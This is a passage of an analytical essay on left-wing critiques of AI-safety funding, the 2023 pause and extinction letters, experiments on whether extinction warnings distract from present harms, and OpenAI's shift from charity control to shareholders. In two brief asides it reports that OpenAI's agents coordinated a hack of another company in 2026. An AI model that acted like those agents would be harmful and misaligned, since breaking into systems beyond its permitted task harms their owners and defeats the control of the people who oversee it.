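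Critics could test for this bias in several ways. Independent reviewers could score old applications without knowing who won, to see whether proposals on ownership failed more often than equally good proposals on other subjects. If a funder drew lots among borderline applicants, researchers could compare the later work of winners and losers. Anyone could count how often grantees criticise a company in which their donors hold shares, and how often they criticise its rivals. Researchers would need records of rejected applications, which funders rarely publish, and would have to allow for the possibility that few people applied to study ownership.

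### Two insiders and their funders

The strongest testimony about donors' influence comes from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (December 2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge centre, argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, describes this approach as three mutually reinforcing beliefs: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare.

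Cremer and Kemp objected to the field's definitions. Bostrom had counted a failure to reach technological maturity, or to spread beyond Earth, as an existential catastrophe. As Grba points out, this puts a fair and sustainable society that stopped inventing in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Anyone studying what could kill everybody must then first accept a view of what humanity is for, one that Cremer and Kemp thought most people did not hold. They also accused the field of sorting risks into arbitrary categories, neglecting what other disciplines know about risk assessment, and recommending remedies that could themselves be dangerous. Grba cites them for the complaint that the field's scholars prefer speculating about AI to studying calamities with plenty of data.

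"Democratising Risk" proposed separating the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction, borrowing methods from other kinds of risk research, recruiting a wider range of people, and giving the public a say in policy recommendations. In the forum post announcing the paper, co-author Cremer went further and called for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and paying for critical work.

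In the post, the authors also described how colleagues had received the drafts. Many had argued fairly and improved the paper. Others had accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders, and had said privately that criticising the movement's central figures might lose people their grants from Open Philanthropy. The authors did not know whether the fear was justified. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

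This is one side's account, and it names no one whom Open Philanthropy punished. But when one funder has most of the money, researchers can be afraid enough to censor themselves even if it never threatens them. Still, the paper came out, and its authors held posts at two of the institutes it criticised. Its remedy is more liberal than socialist, since AI companies could remain privately owned even if the field had many funders and consulted the public.

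Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied the field from outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They used qualitative methods to analyse four places where the community forms and produces knowledge: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares standards for what counts as knowledge. Its recruitment and research support each other, and its members carry their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

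Their study makes the link from grants to careers to research more plausible. It does not show whether the research's conclusions are wrong, since epidemiologists also recruit students, share forums and move into government. The important question is whether outsiders can correct the group's mistakes. Forecasts offer some hope of this because they can eventually be checked against events. Berger, who started out sceptical and had no obvious financial reason to change his mind, admits in his March letter that people who expected advanced AI soon have predicted its progress much better than he did.

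### From Gebru's charge to TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, and the company says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an article for Wired, Gebru (2022) charged that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. She pointed to billionaires close to the movement, among them Tallinn, Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, who had supplied most of Anthropic's money up to then.

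Her case was strong on Anthropic. People who feared advanced AI had funded a company to build it, which is the kind of thing the alliance premise predicts. The claim that they created the race is less convincing. Google and Facebook were investing heavily in AI long before Anthropic existed, and the prospect of profit was enough reason for them to do so.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, later extended the charge to seven movements they called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic 1990s branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway technological change), cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they needed the acronym because linking each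 person to each movement by name had become unmanageable. In the same article, Gebru said she was mainly interested in eugenics.

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and related movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements' dream of a perfected future drives the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They think engineers cannot test such a system properly because it has no defined purpose, and they want developers to build tools for particular jobs instead.

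FHI's history supports part of this. Bostrom and one of his first recruits, Anders Sandberg, had both belonged to the Extropians, and the institute later shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom had sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. After hearing that Torres had found it, he published it in January 2023 with an apology. Torres and others took both the email and the apology as evidence of eugenic motives. Oxford suspended and investigated him, then told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere.

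Crary's history of the term "existential risk" is also open to the usual objection that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Knowing those origins can still help us find hidden assumptions, as with Bostrom's definition, but the assumptions themselves then have to be examined.

A second difficulty is that the label covers people with opposite goals. Some want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known rationalists, wants to shut the work down. The left-wing transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the theory resembled a conspiracy theory and left out the progressive members of these movements. For an anticapitalist, the problem is instead that cosmism adds little to the explanation if investors already expect AI to make them rich. Gebru and Torres could reply that profit alone does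 not explain why companies chose to pursue general intelligence when narrower products might also have been profitable.

### A Marxist on the closure

*Death in academia* (Demarty, 2024), published in the Weekly Worker, discussed FHI's closure. Demarty admitted that he did not know why Oxford had closed the institute, but thought it had fitted badly with a philosophy faculty devoted to technical analysis. He also mocked its attempts to quantify disasters far in the future, calling the results numerology. He argued that a one per cent chance of nuclear war means little unless we know whether the world will then consist of today's states, rival empires or warring gangs, and that calculating this would require a complete theory of how societies change.

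Demarty added that Marxists also plan for the long term, but they want planning to be democratic because new decisions keep arising and no one can settle them all in advance. Bostrom's colleagues, he argued, could rely only on the rich men of Silicon Valley. He doubted that even these men could do what an ethical calculation recommended, because financial markets constrain them too. If he is right, a billionaire persuaded by longtermists has much less freedom to act on their advice than he appears to have.

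This argument is better than his dismissal of the research as worthless. He based much of his scepticism about dangerous AI on the embarrassing errors chatbots made in 2024, but two years later OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of another company over several days. The closure also doesn't support the claim that these centres serve capital. An old university shut down an institute that some of the richest men in the world had supported, apparently because its administrators found it a nuisance.

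### Money from AI shares

Safety work has since become more directly connected to AI profits. Four of the field's larger funders have some tie to an AI company. The 2026 figures are rough, and all but Coefficient's are partly guesswork.

| Funder | AI safety grants expected in 2026 | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Its main donor, Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
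| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $100 million | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 under an earlier name |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million | Its funder, Tallinn, led Anthropic's 2021 investment round |

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so most of the field's money does not yet come from AI shares, but it soon could. All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported in January, and employees have pledged shares that the company says it will match. Forbes at the time put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, an estimate dating from when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion. On that estimate, the founders' pledge is worth around $21 billion. By June the company was worth $965 billion, according to *Anthropic is worth $965 billion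 and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). If the founders' stakes had grown in proportion, the pledge would come to about $109 billion, though new investors will have diluted those stakes. By comparison, Coefficient had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away just over $4 billion by November 2025.

No one knows how much of this money will reach safety work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that a good deal will go to nonprofits close to effective altruism. In February Anthropic began letting current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Coefficient is already encouraging its grantees to grow, partly because it expects a wave of new donations, which Berger links to the AI boom.

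A charity that has received cash from sold Anthropic shares no longer depends on their price, unless it has hired staff in the hope of more gifts. If such a charity successfully campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, Anthropic's value will probably fall, and the charity's future income with it. Its directors may campaign anyway, but left critics no longer have to trace a chain of ideas back to the 1990s to find a conflict of interest, because it will appear in the charity's budget.

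Anthropic is also a donor itself, spending $150 million to place coaches in American nonprofits and help them use AI. Gamboa quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The coaches will work with charities of many kinds, so their presence is little evidence about safety research. But it may make charities more reluctant to criticise a company they rely on.

Donors have also paid people to investigate AI companies. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation of the hack by OpenAI's agents. That counts against the idea that the money buys silence about the industry. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so an equally tough investigation of Anthropic, funded by people who own its shares, would be better evidence.

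### Who else would have paid

Berger defends the early grants by saying that very few philanthropists took rapid AI progress seriously when Open Philanthropy started funding the field in 2015. Open Philanthropy faced no competition from unions or universities. This is a good answer to the claim that donors took over an existing discipline. It is less convincing for the study of existential risk in general, which Martin's gift and the European Union's research money had already funded at Oxford. It also cannot justify one funder's dominance a decade later, when governments and the public have plenty of interest in AI.

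Governments have also begun to fund this research. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with an initial £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Müller and Spielkamp treat the project as another sign that superintelligence has captured official attention. A defender of the field can argue instead that officials with no financial stake examined the problem and found it real. Both readings are less certain because the project's backers include companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists as well as the British and Canadian institutes.

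The sums are also very unequal. At its launch, the Alignment Project had less money than Coefficient commits to AI safety in an average two weeks of 2026. The socialist alternative is to tax donors' fortunes and let a public body award the grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a concentration of wealth "that will break society". He and his co-founders propose to give away most of their wealth, and they will choose the recipients.

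## The 2023 extinction warnings signed by company heads

In May 2023, Dario Amodei and the heads of two rival companies signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Two months earlier, another group had asked the industry to pause its most advanced work for six months. Critics objected, and still do, that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, advertises the product, and invites rules that protect the largest firms.

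### What the signatories asked for

The earlier text was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has collected more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for safety research.

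In the later text, a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety declared that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the request to pause. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that AI's existing harms also needed attention, but the signatories had signed only the sentence itself.

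A company that followed the March letter would have given up six months of its most valuable work. The May statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action, which helps explain how executives, their academic critics and a former president of Estonia could all sign it.

### The missing question of ownership

The Future of Life Institute wrote that decisions about replacing human workers or risking the loss of control over civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It proposed regulating those leaders but would have left every company with its owners, which falls short of the democratic control its wording suggests. It foresaw a time when people would "reap the rewards" of AI but did not discuss how they would divide them. The Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't mention ownership either, but that proves little because the statement is only one sentence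 long. The institute's letter was long enough to cover ownership, since it included a proposal for watermarks.

In a New York Times essay in mid-2023, the writer Evgeny Morozov argued that the pursuit of AI for profit threatened humanity. CEPR (2023), a left-leaning economic think-tank in Washington, objected that he had accepted a false choice between the market and the government. It argued that governments always write the rules under which private firms operate, and gave patents and copyrights as its first example. OpenAI's rights over a model and a novelist's claim against OpenAI for training on her book both depend on laws that a legislature can rewrite. CEPR's argument therefore supports reformers more than revolutionaries, since it suggests that a society could change who profits from AI and still have private companies.

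Morozov returned to the subject in Boston Review. In a passage quoted in Conffab's *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?*, he describes a creed among investors, executives and start-up founders that only markets can provide technological infrastructure. He complains that the public can no longer imagine essential information services outside Silicon Valley. The pause letter is a fair example, because its signatories could imagine a government halting the laboratories but did not suggest government ownership.

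Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published the first organised reply within days, through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on the dangers of large language models over which Gebru left Google, and the Future of Life Institute had cited it in support of the pause. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks, but accused the institute of addressing none of the harm AI was already doing. They listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The accusation was too strong, because the institute had asked whether machines should fill people's information channels with propaganda, and the watermarks were meant to help with that.

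Gebru and her co-authors called the race to build larger systems "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say. They did not call for taking the companies from their owners. A reformer could accept all of this, so the reply supports much of the ownership premise but none of the remedy premise.

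The Future of Life Institute's view of competition was closer to Marx's than its critics' view was. Marx thought that competition compelled capitalists to act as they did, whatever their personal wishes. The institute likewise described the laboratories as "locked in" a race and asked for a pause that would apply to all of them at once. Gebru and her co-authors stressed that executives had choices. Some later critics have drawn on Marx to argue that talk of an "out-of-control race" hides the people who set its speed. Executives do set the speed, but one who slows down may lose customers to the others. A six-month pause would have left that pressure in place, and the companies would have gone back to competing for profits when it ended.

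### Distraction from present harm

In June 2023, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a later reply, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. Mitchell had made a similar complaint about the pause letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

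Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not drop unsupported ones unnoticed.

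The experiment divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to do so within ten years, and how much that would matter.

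The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many tests the researchers ran. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | 0.00 |
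| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, although this effect was less certain when the third experiment used a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about anything else. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, each rating more statements, found no such fall.

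The University of Zurich's announcement quotes Hoes's conclusion that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A defender of AI safety went further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, writing that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". The experiments cannot support that stronger claim, because participants saw five headlines in a single survey, while the critics worry about years of coverage. Nor did the experiments measure what legislators and donors do. Legislators have limited time for bills, so they may have to choose between addressing extinction and biased hiring software even if voters fear both equally.

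Extinction warnings may also have too little effect on the public to distract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, critics have less reason to worry that the warnings distract the public, but the small number of people who write laws and award grants may respond differently.

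*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and finds most of its premises unsupported. The paper points out that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper also cites evidence from 2023 that public interest in AI ethics and funding for AI ethics groups had held steady or grown. This shows that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much more attention they would have received without the warnings, because interest in everything to do with AI was growing at the time. Risto Uuk, one of the seven researchers who wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, so a critic might want people with less at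 stake to repeat the analysis. The paper also acknowledges that some choices compete, since removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may do nothing about extinction.

The computer scientist Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes a kind of distraction that would not show up in a count of bills. He imagines a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons tied to her sex. The system's makers can call it safe because it works as they intended and has not been hacked. Unless the system explains its decisions, she cannot prove that it discriminated. Deepak P. fears that a narrow idea of safety will replace older demands for transparency and give harmful products "a veneer". His evidence that this has already changed European law is weak because he compares the wording of the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act with a press release about the 2023 agreement, not with legal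 text.

### Free advertising

Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a salesman's exaggerated claims and adds only that the results will be terrible. Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* similarly treats predictions of doom and of abundance as two ways to promote one product. The word reappeared in 2026, when socialists argued over a proposed ban on superintelligence.

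Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe how talk of extinction could promote an AI company. It makes the company's software sound powerful, which is good publicity, and its jobs sound important, which helps with hiring. It also signals to investors that enormous capabilities are coming. They add that academics can serve these interests without meaning to. They also note that critics call such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. An AI company would presumably rather discuss whether its next model might outwit humanity than how much it pays the people who rate its current model's answers.

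Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that the warnings increased investment and found none. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while extinction was in the news, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and frightened other people. The timing supports this explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter. This is evidence against the claim that the warnings created the boom. The claim that they helped a little is harder to refute, because nobody can observe the same boom without them.

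Meta is a better test of whether warnings of extinction were good advertising, because it was also selling itself to investors as an AI company in 2023. Its leaders did not sign, and Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, was publicly sceptical of such predictions. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. But investors may be attracted to a machine that is dangerous because it is clever, in a way that smokers are not attracted to the danger of cigarettes. Meta also gave some of its models away for anyone to modify, a strategy that strict safety rules would have threatened. The companies may therefore have had different interests, and some may have benefited from the publicity.

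The charge of criti-hype also requires critics to show that the technology is weaker than the warnings imply, because criti-hype has to exaggerate. Gebru and her co-authors called the pause letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary, which was reasonable given what GPT-4 could do. That position has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026, though a hack is far less serious than extinction. A true warning can also help companies sell their products, so the fact that they profit from a warning is no reason to disbelieve it.

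### Rules that protect the largest firms

Bristow and colleagues report two complaints about regulation, each of which would lead one to expect a different kind of law. The first is that large companies want burdensome rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. The second is that large companies want rules for imaginary future systems so that officials leave present products alone.

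The first complaint depends on how a rule treats small firms. Suppose safety audits cost every developer £10 million a year. A company with revenue of £10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of £20 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule despite the expense, because the rule would ruin its smaller competitors. If the law exempted small developers, the large company would lose this advantage.

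The pause letter does not fit this pattern well. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which few companies could afford to train. OpenAI would have kept the best model for another six months, but its rivals could have used the time to catch up. Musk, who signed, launched his own AI company later that year, so a pause might have suited him. That is a reason to suspect his motives, but it is little evidence about the motives of the other 31,000 signatories.

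Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Proposals like this made critics suspect him of trying to shut out competitors.

In 2024, the year after the warnings, AI companies were divided over SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. Small firms were exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws and to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted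 work.

OpenAI's conduct is consistent with the capture charge, since a company that wanted rules to burden its competitors would dislike a bill that burdened only the largest companies. But it shows how little Altman committed himself to by signing the statement. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. If that is true, Altman called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority while his employees could not speak freely to the officials who would have to act on it.

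The Center for AI Safety's conduct after the statement counts against the premise that safety groups protect their allies in the industry. Soon after collecting Altman's signature, the organisation was fighting his company over SB 1047, a bill co-sponsored by its political arm. The companies also did not obtain the federal licensing system that critics had feared. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler", using investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to help American firms. Companies that receive such help and face few obligations have little need to capture regulators through safety rules.

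Swoboda and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about who gets heard. Executives used money and connections to dominate policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about superintelligence. On this account, the extinction statement reflected the power that company heads already had. Left critics could accept that and still ask why a safety organisation wanted to add to that power.

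### Proposals to join the two camps

By 2023, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harm had become so hostile to each other that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals. They call the camps Alignment and Ethics, and regard both as stereotypes. In these stereotypes, Alignment fears a machine that escapes control and looks for technical solutions, while Ethics blames social inequality and thinks the machine is mostly hype. They quote Bender's explanation that the rich prefer to worry about extinction because AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everyone else.

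Bristow and colleagues think the two camps disagree largely about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Both camps distrust the companies, see competition as a cause of harm and support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments give each set of concerns its own team, that researchers from both camps test disputed claims together, and that people say publicly when the other side is right. Some in the Ethics camp also want the other side to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the fear is justified. That seems easy to concede, since people can admit it and still believe in the danger.

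They also recommend democratic processes, so that no single community controls AI. Their examples include an OpenAI-funded grant programme for public input and a discussion forum organised by Meta. A socialist would point out that the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

The Future of Life Institute also tried to answer the charge that warnings about future threats distract from present harm. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, in a letter proposing three US policies to deal with both. The letter's title began "AI Licensing for a Better Future", which left the alliance open to the charge of regulatory capture. The institute later built a much wider coalition, with members from the left, the right and the labour movement.

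Some effective altruists have proposed a more openly political alliance between people who think AI is a crude imitator of text and people who think it is almost a superintelligence. They argue that in either case a few unaccountable companies impose the risk on everyone else, so both camps could work to restrain those companies through competition law, copyright lawsuits, liability for harm and limits on computing power. This proposal is closer to the left critique than either of the 2023 warnings, although its supporters blame the companies' power and do not ask who should own them. Other effective altruists worry that people in a broad coalition will stop saying what they think, for fear of offending their allies.

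The two camps share an opponent, but that does not mean they have the same demands. A limit on computing power would do nothing for a courier whose wages are set by an app, and a law on couriers' wages would not slow the training of larger models. A coalition strong enough to win both would not have to choose, but one that could win only the limit on computing power would have to explain to couriers why it put that first.

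## OpenAI's change from charity to shareholder company

When Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, a charity controlled his company, OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, he had told the Senate that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI had ordinary shareholders, and the charity held about a quarter of the shares. The founders chose the original legal form to keep a safety mission above the interests of private owners, so OpenAI's history is a good test of whether a legal form can do that.

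### The charity and the profit cap

Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In an email that year, Altman suggested a structure in which the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Such a nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose. The state attorney general, who supervises charities, can sue them if they do not.

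OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations, according to the open letter Not For Private Gain (2025). Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on the board. But the founders concluded they needed billions for computing power, and in 2019 they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Altman later said they had wanted "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

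The charity controlled the subsidiary, and investors signed agreements that put the charity's mission ahead of their returns. In its charter, OpenAI had already promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. It later reserved AGI for the charity to govern. It also capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and everything above the cap went to the charity.

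An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive the other $4 billion. Few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought AGI might make possible. Altman once said such a company might capture all the future value in the universe, which "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

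### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned five days after he was dismissed, and three of the four directors soon left the board.

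The board had the legal right to do what it did, but it could not force engineers to stay, and it depended on Microsoft for computing power. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in 1998 that power in a firm comes from access to critical resources as well as from ownership. At OpenAI, the critical resources were chips and skilled people.

Altman's dismissal was less clearly a contest between safety and profit than it looked. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision and concluded that the old directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven them to dismiss him. Sceptics may discount the review because the new board commissioned it. The old directors gave staff almost no reasons for the dismissal, and they might have kept more support if they had explained it.

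Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That makes it hard to call the revolt a victory for labour in the Marxist sense. The staff used a classic labour tactic, threatening to walk out together, to restore a chief executive whose success would make them rich.

### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The charity would lose control of the business, hold a minority of the shares, and spend its money on health care, education and science.

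OpenAI told a court that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on the right to withhold promised money, or demand some of their investment back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

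"Not For Private Gain" asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. Ten of the signatories had worked at OpenAI. One of them, Nisan Stiennon, told NBC DFW that OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed". Another, Page Hedley, told AP that he ultimately worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter for ignoring present harms, signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction. So did Zingales, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and staff of Encode, the youth organisation that had campaigned with the Future of Life Institute. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, campaigned separately.

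The signatories wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain why the safeguards Altman had praised in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. They also asked for six protections:

- The leaders of OpenAI should have a legal duty to its mission.
- Profit and winning the race to AGI should rank below that mission.
- The attorneys general, among others, should be able to enforce the duty.
- The profit cap should stay.
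- The promise to stop and assist a safer project should stay.
- AGI should belong to the charity or a similar body, and no commercial company or investor should own it.

They added that the board needed its own staff and budget, and that any director who had undermined the integrity of its decision should leave. They believed no price could compensate the charity for losing control, and compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

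### A partial retreat

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025) attributes this decision to engagement and prompting by the two attorneys general. But OpenAI also confirmed that it would abolish the profit cap. It said the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many AGI companies.

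A second letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why control of a public benefit corporation could be nearly worthless. A shareholder with a majority of the votes can elect directors and sometimes dismiss them, but it does not run the company. The directors must still weigh profit against purpose, no matter who appointed them. Only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the purpose, and there was no reported case of any doing so in the more than ten years since Delaware had created this type of company.

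Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Garrison Lovely obtained the letter for his newsletter, Obsolete, and concluded that OpenAI seemed to fear delays to its fundraising more than the danger it was founded to prevent.

### What the campaign won and lost

The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after extracting 20 concessions. The table is based on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

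| Safeguard | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Charity controls the company | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Yes | No | Partly, through the charity's powers and the 20 concessions |
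| Promise to stop and assist a safer project | Yes | No by default | Yes, but outside the certificate of incorporation |
| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charity receives profits above the cap | Yes | No | No |
| Charity's share of the company | About 2 per cent | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, and possibly more later |

The most valuable concession concerns the charity's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but this does not show whether the committee would overrule the executives.

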